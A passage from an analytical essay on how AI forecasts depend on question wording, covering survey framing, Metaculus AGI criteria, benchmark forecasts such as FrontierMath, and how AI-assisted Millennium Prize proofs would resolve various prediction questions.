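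This could explain why extinction through loss of control, which suggests a concrete story, seemed more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. In the occupation question, unpacking may have made a yes seem less likely. Someone who has just thought about surgeons, and then about which job will be automated last, has several reasons in mind why full automation might take a very long time. Details in a question can therefore raise or lower a forecast, depending on whether they bring to mind ways for the event to happen or obstacles to it.

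Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to drift towards any number or option that people have just seen. In the follow-up survey, the extinction odds ended up close to the 1 in 10 million odds of becoming president. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) raises the same concern about a LEAP question with three scenarios for 2030, even the slowest of which includes considerable progress.

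People also treat a question as a hint about what the asker expects. If a survey mentions lightning strikes, respondents may assume that the asker wants a tiny number. A list of future milestones suggests that nobody has reached them yet. Scott Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the 2022 AI Impacts survey kept some milestones that AI had already reached, to match the 2016 list. A program had beaten top professional poker players in 2019, but the researchers surveyed predicted that this would happen in 2027.

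The researchers did just as badly on milestones that had not yet been met when they were surveyed, so hints can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and, according to the judges Alexander cites, met five more milestones. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

### No settled belief, or two different events?

Alexander thinks most of these experts had no considered view and made one up when asked. He compares them to respondents in a 2010 poll, who were more likely to support the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". The other explanation is that the experts do have beliefs, and the two wordings describe different events. Connacher Murphy, a LEAP author, leaned toward this explanation in a reply to Bouchard, calling the view that tasks are the same as occupations "reasonably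 disputed".

Logic can help decide between the two readings when one event includes another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out conditions that coherent forecasts must meet and uses them to test AI models. Four of the main conditions are below, where F(P) is the forecast for statement P.

| Check | Statements | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P, and its opposite | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
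| Paraphrase | P and Q are equivalent | F(P) = F(Q) |
| Consequence | P implies Q | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| And/or | P, Q, both, and at least one | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |

Researchers can run these checks before the outcome is known, which is useful for questions about 2100. The checks also catch mistakes that are certain to worsen a forecaster's score. A model that gives 60% both to an event and to its opposite gets a total Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever happens, while one that gives 50% to each gets 0.50.

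The XPT's participants failed the consequence check. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a survey that the institute gave them after the tournament. They estimated the probability that by 2100 world output in some year would exceed the previous annual record by more than 15%. They also estimated the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as exactly that kind of growth.

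| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts only | 15% | 5% |

Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the numbers on the right should be at least as high as those on the left. The AI experts instead gave the more likely event a third of the probability they gave the less likely one. They may have responded to the label "transformative AI" and paid little attention to the definition. If so, they had a different event in mind because of the label rather than the criteria.

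The answer format also mattered in this survey. About 26% of superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. The survey didn't reward accuracy, so participants may have taken less care than they did in the tournament.

Other answers from the same people fit better with the view that the questions described different events. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median date was 2060 for an AI system that could pass four specified tests, including a two-hour Turing test and an old Atari game. In the later survey, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that could fully substitute for human labor or change the economy as profoundly as that would. The second requirement is much harder to meet, so a forecaster could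 easily give both answers without changing their beliefs.

Researchers can give a language model both wordings in separate conversations, so its first answer can't affect its second. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) uses short prompts that describe an everyday situation and add one piece of information, either as something the model has learned or as something that "someone said". The model then estimates how likely a further statement is to be true. Hearsay is usually weaker evidence, so the two versions should often get different answers. A paraphrase check looks for matching answers instead, and it only works if the two questions mean the same thing.

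For questions about AI, it is often disputed whether two wordings mean the same thing. The 17-year and 34-year answers are about the same event, defined the same way, so a difference in meaning can't explain the gap. The two growth questions are almost as clear, and so is the extinction survey, which asked about the same catastrophe in percentages and in odds. All three cases support the view that many respondents have no precise belief to report.

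The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is weaker evidence for that view, because the two versions also differed in their assumptions and in the questions that came before. AI Impacts could learn more by asking one group about occupations without the questions on individual jobs, and another about tasks without the assumption that science continues undisturbed. If the forecast dates were still decades apart, the definitions would be the most likely cause.

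AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 described the results as "coming soon". Murphy has said that LEAP includes its own tests of framing. For now, comparing forecasts from different surveys can badly mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. The definition covered only non-physical work, and the forecast assumed that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had given 2047 for AI that could do every task, including physical ones. A reader who compared the two dates might think that experts had become more skeptical about AI.

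Repeating a question word for word gives a better idea of how opinion has changed. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts' forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. LEAP asked twice, nine months apart, how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

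## What do questions about general AI and benchmarks measure?

Two questions about general AI have been open on Metaculus since 2020, so readers can follow opinion on each without comparing different surveys. The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in January, and the harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in August. Commentators often quote the predicted date from either question as the forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), although both questions depend on a short list of tests.

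### Four tests for weakly general AI

Our World in Data (2023) quotes the criteria for the weak question. The answer is the date on which someone announces a single, unified software system that can do all of the following:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which.
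- Score at least 90% on a Winograd schema test. Each item depends on what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big."
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

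The system must be unified, so a bundle of specialized programs doesn't count. The question can be settled in three ways: the system demonstrates all four abilities, its developers make a confident and credible statement that it has them, or the question's author, Anthony Aguirre, and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The question resolves to the date when the developers first described the system in public, so a vote in 2028 could put the arrival of weakly general AI in 2026.

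The stronger question requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also use robotics to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on tests of expert knowledge and programming.

These are the community's median dates at several moments. The February 2026 figure comes from a copy of the question on the Longterm Wiki.

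| When | Weak question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| November 2026 | | April 2030 |

In the first ten months of 2025, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved ten months later, so forecasters expected it to be as far away in October as they had in January. The date for the stronger version started at 4 April 2030, moved back by three years, and then returned to 15 April 2030 in Metaculus' November figure. Someone who compared only the first and last of these dates, recorded almost two years apart, would miss the three-year change between them.

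The weak question was still open in mid-2026, and the stronger one was still open in November. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether the new model met the definition. A developer's statement can settle the weak question only if it is about the four tests, and Brockman was talking about AGI in general.

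### What holds the date back?

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from 2023, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who can keep asking about any weak point in the bot. In the finals of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, four judges each questioned four bot-human pairs for 25 minutes a pair. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver.

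The Loebner Prize organizers held the last contest with judges in 2018, ran one more in 2019 in a different format, and then stopped. The weak question therefore referred to a contest that no longer existed when the question opened. Five forecasters answered Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), with a median of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 forecasters and closed at 60%. It was still unresolved in late 2024.

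The weak question can still be resolved after the end of the prize because it asks for a test "of the type" that would win silver, and anyone can organize one. But somebody has to decide which tests are similar enough. To interpret this criterion, Metaculus' administrators had to go back to old transcripts, in which judges had asked the bots Winograd questions.

A modern model may also fail by showing more knowledge than a person would have. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a program that gives the exact population of Norway doesn't seem human. A judge could also ask how to make a chemical weapon and recognize the model by its standard refusal. A company that wanted a capable model to pass would have to train it to hide both its knowledge and its rules, and few customers want that.

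The math in the SAT criterion is no longer difficult for AI, and the test is now one of the easiest on the list. But the criterion also requires that a model has trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies train their models on enormous amounts of text and seldom disclose all of it, and it is very unlikely that any leading model has seen so few. Read literally, the criterion probably excludes every leading model.

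Blockchain News reported in February 2026 that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, considered the game Montezuma's Revenge the only test left. On a Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader who bet on no gave the game and the "unified system" rule as the reasons. AI may already be able to pass the game test. On Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), the median of 61 forecasters was at one point January 2026 for learning the game in under half an hour, a tiny fraction of the time that the weak question allows. A specialized program might do that, though, and the weak question needs a general system. Someone has to test such a system on this 1980s game and publish the result, and no AI company earns anything by doing so. The Angry Birds question has the same trivial pathway.

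The game probably delays the date most, since the committee could reasonably overlook the SAT rule and many people think that models can already pass the Turing test. But we can't confirm this from the published date. One forecaster might be sure that AI will meet every criterion other than the game by September 2027, and give a 50% chance that anyone will have run the game by then. Another might be sure that AI will pass the game by then, and give a 50% chance that it will fool the judges. Both have a median of September 2027, but only the second forecaster's median reflects doubt about what AI will be able to do.

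The two tests differ greatly in how useful they are to someone planning for AI. A program that can fool a suspicious expert for 25 minutes could also impersonate a colleague or a relative, so a bank would want to know when to expect one. Hardly any decision depends on a public demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge. A bank that used the combined date to plan for impersonation could easily prepare too late.

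The delay also affects other forecasts. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and superintelligence, and in mid-2026 the median forecast was 28 months. If nobody tests an AI system on the Atari game for another two years, that interval shrinks by two years even though AI has developed at the same speed.

### A definition based on jobs

All of the weak question's tests are short compared with most jobs. A system could pass them and still be unable to carry out a month-long project. It could also do most office work while the question stayed open. In its eighth LEAP survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI by the work a system can do. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially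 available and do the work at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on this, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. The chance by 2039, the experts' lower quartile, is about 20%. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The date by which AGI is more likely than not would then fall between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

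That is about 20 years later than the date on Metaculus' stronger question, even though that question includes a physical task. The LEAP definition is more demanding in another way, because it isn't met if AI falls short in even one occupation. The forecasters are also different people, so we can't tell from the gap whether LEAP's experts are more skeptical about the technology.

The same survey included a question about a model's time horizon, which is much easier to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task, in hours of work by a human expert, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80%, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR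 added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

The median expert gave 2030 as the year for a horizon of 8 hours, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. After Mythos, reaching 8 hours would take less than one and a half more doublings.

### Benchmarks and the Olympiad

METR's time horizon is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Benchmark questions are popular with forecasters because a published number settles them, usually quickly. These questions also provide most of the evidence on how well people predict AI.

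The XPT's 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made their forecasts in 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's near-term questions. The two groups were about equally accurate across these questions, but both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance, and experts 21.4%, to the best score achieved by mid-2025 on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Treated as forecasts on a yes-or-no question, the Olympiad forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

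Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which met the gold-medal standard. The Olympiad prediction is the only success among the five settled predictions on the AI Forecast Ledger scorecard of August 2026.

Even this question had a gap in its wording. Traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether a new model would count if a company tested it after the contest on problems it had not seen. One trader thought it should, because the people behind the original bet had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. The question could also be read as requiring a result at the time of the contest. Gemini's score in July made the argument irrelevant, but without it, a model released in December could have forced a judge to choose between the two readings.

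Forecasters who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts that 421 people, mostly readers of the newsletter AI Digest, had made for the end of 2025. Half of the forecasters expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
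| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI's review first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3%. The group later changed it to 72.6%, which raised the forecasters' error from about 6 points to about 13, but the review still describes the forecast as "fairly close". The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks two newer models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. How a benchmark question resolves therefore depends on who runs the test, as with the Atari criterion, but companies have a commercial reason to publish good benchmark scores.

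Survey respondents also gave a median forecast of a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for AI persuasion from medium to high. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, and the question ended without an answer.

### Which version of FrontierMath?

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark, consists of unpublished math problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. In LEAP's first survey, in mid-2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 75% of them by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The best score was 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, an AI writer and LEAP panel member, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

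The apparent miss of more than four years comes from comparing a forecast and a score for different versions of the benchmark. Murphy and colleagues had asked about the first three of four difficulty tiers, as they stood in April 2025. The 98% that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports is for Tier 4, so it doesn't count. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) explains that the group released a new version on 12 June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on Tiers 1–3. Todd compares the 94% with a score of 40% from the end of 2025, before the correction, so part of that rise came from repairing the test.

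Under the LEAP researchers' plan, the institute would pay to test leading models on the original problems if Epoch AI altered the benchmark beyond adding Tier 4. If that testing proved impossible, the institute would decide the answer with help from at least three outside experts.

The first of these rules could make 75% almost impossible to reach. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed another 5, which is 43% of the set. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the recorded answer is wrong. If every faulty problem had a wrong recorded answer, a perfect mathematician would score 57%. Some faults were probably milder, and a model can sometimes guess what a badly worded problem was meant to ask. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had estimated that about a third of problems had fatal errors, which implies a maximum score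 of around 67%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% on the original problems, which is already close to these limits.

A judge who applied the rule strictly might therefore announce 60% and give the best score to a panelist who had expected slow progress. The institute would do better to use the corrected problems, even though that departs from the published criteria, because the panelists were trying to predict mathematical ability, not the number of mistakes in the answer key.

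The criteria also let the institute adjust the result if a model had seen the problems in training. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, along with solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions the company has and 42% of the others. Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant, so there is no good case for an adjustment so far.

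Even so, the experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on these problems. They expected it to fail on a quarter of them at the end of 2030, but in June 2026 a model failed on about an eighth of the repaired ones.

Todd's own error is harder to measure. He says he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but the LEAP question asked for scores by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. If the 32% was his forecast for 1 January 2026, he was only 8 points too low.

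### From scores to effects

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that experts underestimated it too, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Amodei's prediction about code fits the upper end of that range, since Anthropic's prospectus puts the share above 90% at 18 months after the speech.

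Todd attributes his early mistakes partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. On a steady trend, he says, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly. Both problems affect many questions at once, and scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Ten missed benchmark forecasts are therefore much weaker evidence of poor judgement than ten misses on unrelated subjects.

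Forecasters can be accurate about benchmarks but wrong about AI's effects on society, or the reverse. The people in Epoch AI's review who predicted FrontierMath almost perfectly expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Todd, who was too cautious about mathematics, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026.

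Better benchmark forecasts would not settle the main disagreement about when AI will transform the economy. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AI capable of this is decades away. An important part of their disagreement is what high scores mean for real work. If both expect a benchmark to reach 90%, no one can use the result to judge which of them is right. In the survey, people who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

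Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on real-world effects, partly because forecasters had so little to extrapolate from. Questions about these effects are harder to write, as Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) illustrates. In January 2026 its author predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete that year, and by early March the forecast was clearly too low. The author had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, that forecast seemed wrong too, but the author looked more closely and found the answer more ambiguous.

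## When does a Millennium Prize Problem count as solved by AI?

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven hard mathematics problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for solving each. When LEAP's panelists made forecasts about them in mid-2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In the autumn of 2026, AI played a large part in solving two more. Even so, panelists who thought this had almost no chance of happening by the end of 2027 will probably get excellent scores.

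### The LEAP question

In its second survey, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Under the criteria in the appendix to Murphy and colleagues' report, the answer is yes only if there are "credible reports by CMI" (the Clay Mathematics Institute) that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. The help is substantial if at least three of five mathematicians who specialize in the field agree that AI's part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". If there are no credible reports, the answer is no.

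Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and one of the LEAP report's coauthors, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute had declared the problem solved, so he looked up its rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* list three conditions that a solution must meet before the Clay Institute will even consider it:

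- A qualifying outlet has published it.
- At least two years have passed since then.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's full rules, *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), describe a qualifying outlet as a refereed publication of worldwide repute, with a named editorial board and a public refereeing process. The institute can relax these requirements if experts advise it that a published solution is probably correct, but it cannot shorten the two-year wait. Once a solution meets all three conditions, the institute decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, who report "within a reasonable time". Nobody can ask the institute to confirm a solution's status in the meantime.

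Mayland noted that a yes resolution by the end of 2027 would require a qualifying publication by the end of 2025, only months after the survey, and then immediate action by the Clay Institute. He put the chance at 2%, rising to 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

For 2030, the median expert gave 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%, about half Mayland's figure. The biggest influence on his forecast was an early 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland thought other panelists might have missed the remark, or might have lowered their forecasts because of the Clay Institute's detailed rules. The published medians are consistent with either explanation, so they don't show whether the panelists doubted AI's ability to solve a problem or only that a solution would meet the rules in time.

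Because of the two-year wait, recognition by the end of 2030 requires publication by the end of 2028. So if Mayland was consistent, he gave at least a 40% chance that a journal would publish an AI-assisted solution by then.

### Two proofs in eleven weeks

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians had found that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a solution develops a singularity, a point where it breaks down. Press coverage had named Navier-Stokes as the problem Hassabis probably had in mind. His predicted date was only a few months off, but the solution came from a rival company.

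On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his announcement, in which he describes steering the work toward combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

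The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, confirmed it within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the exact Mathlib statement experts had already vetted, rather than an easier statement with the same name. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof itself.

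The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, but hardly anyone understands why it is true. Readers have the code and a four-page note. The Chinese science news site 科学网, in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), reports that the written version of the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge judged it too long to release.

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). The institute calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and expects the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It acknowledges that its rules date from when formal verification was far less developed, but it defends their principles and the "unhurried" pace of its evaluations.

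### The earliest possible date

The two-year waiting period starts when a qualifying outlet publishes a solution, not when Lean verifies the proof. If a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day of the Clay Institute's statement, the institute could not have awarded the prize before 4 December 2028. For Navier-Stokes, the earliest date would be 8 September 2028, even if OpenAI's own release counted as the qualifying publication. Both dates are well after LEAP's first deadline.

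| LEAP deadline | Latest qualifying publication | Mayland's forecast | Likely answer, if LEAP follows the Clay Institute's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | End of 2025 | 2% | No |
| End of 2030 | End of 2028 | 40% | Uncertain |
| End of 2040 | End of 2038 | 80% | Yes |

The answer for 2030 now depends mostly on referees and committees. If the Clay Institute's committee needs a year, a journal has to publish one of the two solutions by the end of 2027. Mayland notes that the institute announced the Poincaré prize seven years after the proof was published. The same delay from 2026 would mean recognition in 2033, after the second deadline but well before the third.

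A no for 2027 gives Mayland's 2% forecast a Brier score of 0.02² = 0.0004, which is almost perfect. If the test had been the proof itself, the same forecast would score 0.98² = 0.9604, which is almost as bad as possible. Grading him on the second number would be unfair, because he would have given a different forecast for that question. A forecast of 30%, for instance, would have scored 0.49. But a reader who took his 2% as the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 would have been badly misled. In the formula for P(R), the hit rate for that deadline was close to zero, so his forecast would have been tiny whatever he thought of AI.

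The scores could also reward forecasters who underestimated AI. Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public with poorer forecasting records were slightly more likely to expect faster progress on this question. If the question resolves as no for 2027, their records will get worse even though AI did what they expected.

There is a plausible argument that 2027 should resolve as yes. The LEAP criteria require credible reports that a solution "has been found", and don't mention a prize or the two-year wait. The Clay Institute's December statement describes a proof as "found and formally verified". If the Forecasting Research Institute accepted this as a credible report, and three of its five mathematicians agreed that Claude's help was substantial, Mayland would get the 0.9604 after all.

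"No" is still the better reading of the criteria. The Clay Institute was describing Alpöge's announcement, and it made clear that its own standard had not yet been met. In late November it still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to 科学网. The Forecasting Research Institute has also published Mayland's interpretation without correcting it. But the criteria could have ruled out the other reading with one sentence naming the prize.

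The five mathematicians would probably find the Riemann case easy to judge. Alpöge describes the help in detail, and credits Claude with the suggestion that he thought would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Navier-Stokes is harder, since people disagree about where the ideas came from. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* raises the possibility that OpenAI's models used data from two mathematicians who were working on a similar result. If they did, an expert might doubt that the AI's contribution was original, or suspect that people could have made it without AI.

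### Other questions about the same proofs

Several websites have asked about the same achievement under different rules. A Kalshi market, whose terms appear in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, has the strictest requirement for official recognition. The Clay Institute must announce an award, and the solution must be "a positive proof as originally stated", not a disproof, unless the market specifically allows one. The Clay Institute accepts a resolution of Navier-Stokes in either direction, but a trader could argue that a blow-up is a disproof. Traders might therefore still dispute whether the solution counts after the Clay Institute has paid the prize.

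Kalshi's traders seem to have read the Clay Institute's rules less closely than Mayland did. In June 2026, before either proof, their prices implied a 13% chance of an award before 2028. Such an award would have required a qualifying publication by the end of 2025, and no accepted solution existed. The price may have been that high partly because anyone betting against an award would have had to tie up 87 cents for a year and a half to make 13.

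Other questions put more weight on how much of the work AI did. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a paper in a peer-reviewed journal. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or "an officially accepted Clay Institute submission", although the institute does not accept submissions. Humans may build the AI and check the formatting, but may not add "new logical steps or insights". The Riemann proof almost certainly fails this test, because Alpöge supplied part of the strategy. The Navier-Stokes result is borderline. Quanta describes the agents as autonomous, but the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked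 together.

Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* avoids a yes-or-no ruling on whether an AI worked independently by offering separate answers for a human, an AI and a collaboration. But it requires publication in a prestigious journal. If no journal publishes a proof in time, the winning answer will be "No proof", even if computers have already checked one. In February 2026 traders gave that answer a 75% chance. Another Manifold market, on whether OpenAI will be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, requires only the public release of a proof that turns out to be valid for a yes.

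| Question | Peer review? | Must AI work alone? | Clay Institute award? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, by end of 2027 | Yes, through the Clay Institute's rules | No | Recognition | No |
| Kalshi, before 2028 (Solflare) | Yes, through the Clay Institute's rules | No, AI need not be involved | Yes | No |
| Metaculus, date for an independent AI | Yes | Yes | No | Date of a Navier-Stokes paper, if the agents count as independent |
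| Manifold, year of AI solution | Yes, or Clay Institute acceptance | Yes | No | 2025–2029, if the agents count as autonomous |
| Manifold, Riemann by 2028 | Yes | No, the answers divide by who did the work | No | Collaboration, or "No proof" if journals are slow |
| Manifold, OpenAI first to prove Riemann | No | No | No | No, since Alpöge and Claude came first |

Some questions had deadlines so early that their wording made no difference. One Manifold market would have resolved yes if two reputable papers, even preprints, had credited an AI as the main solver by the end of June 2025. Another, *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, would have resolved yes even if the AI had only written out a proof that a human had found, but no proof existed by its deadline at the end of 2025.

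The Manifold question about the year of an AI solution requires a refereed paper as evidence, but it uses the year of the first public version, even if that was a preprint. If a journal publishes the Navier-Stokes proof in 2029, the answer will still be based on 2026, when the proof first became public.

### How much was real surprise?

Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 is consistent with the 2026 proofs, so we can't tell from it whether AI surprised him. Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis are more informative. In November 2025, a Metaculus forecast shown beside isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) predicted a solution in December 2059. Mowshowitz reports that Metaculus forecasters expected one in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and in about 2035 just before the announcement.

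That last forecast was about nine years too late. If forecasters had added three years to allow for a journal's refereeing and a two-year wait, the other six would still reflect surprise about mathematics. Mowshowitz fairly cautions that many forecasters rarely update their numbers, so just before the proof they probably expected a date earlier than 2035. But he doubts they expected one anywhere near 2026.

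Claude also considered a proof very unlikely. The forecaster Peter Wildeford shared an answer in which it put the chance of one within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Requirements about journals or prizes can't explain that error. When Claude reviewed the mistake, it said it had failed to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

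The forecasters had little warning. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof runs from an OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks. Navier-Stokes was less surprising, at least to people who had taken Hassabis seriously. In November 2025, the forecast on isinlor's question was a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, whichever one it was.

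Forecasts about whether anyone at all would solve a problem were hard to reconcile. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had closed by January 2025 with the community at 58%. Ten months later, the site's median date for the next solution was September 2031, with a 25% chance before October 2028. The second group of forecasters was smaller and may have had different criteria in mind, but its much greater pessimism is odd after a year of rapid progress in AI.

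Within a week of the Riemann proof, the price of a contract on somebody resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction. He also thinks 16% was too high for a verified answer by the end of 2026, which was 37 days away.

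### Is the slow rule a good one?

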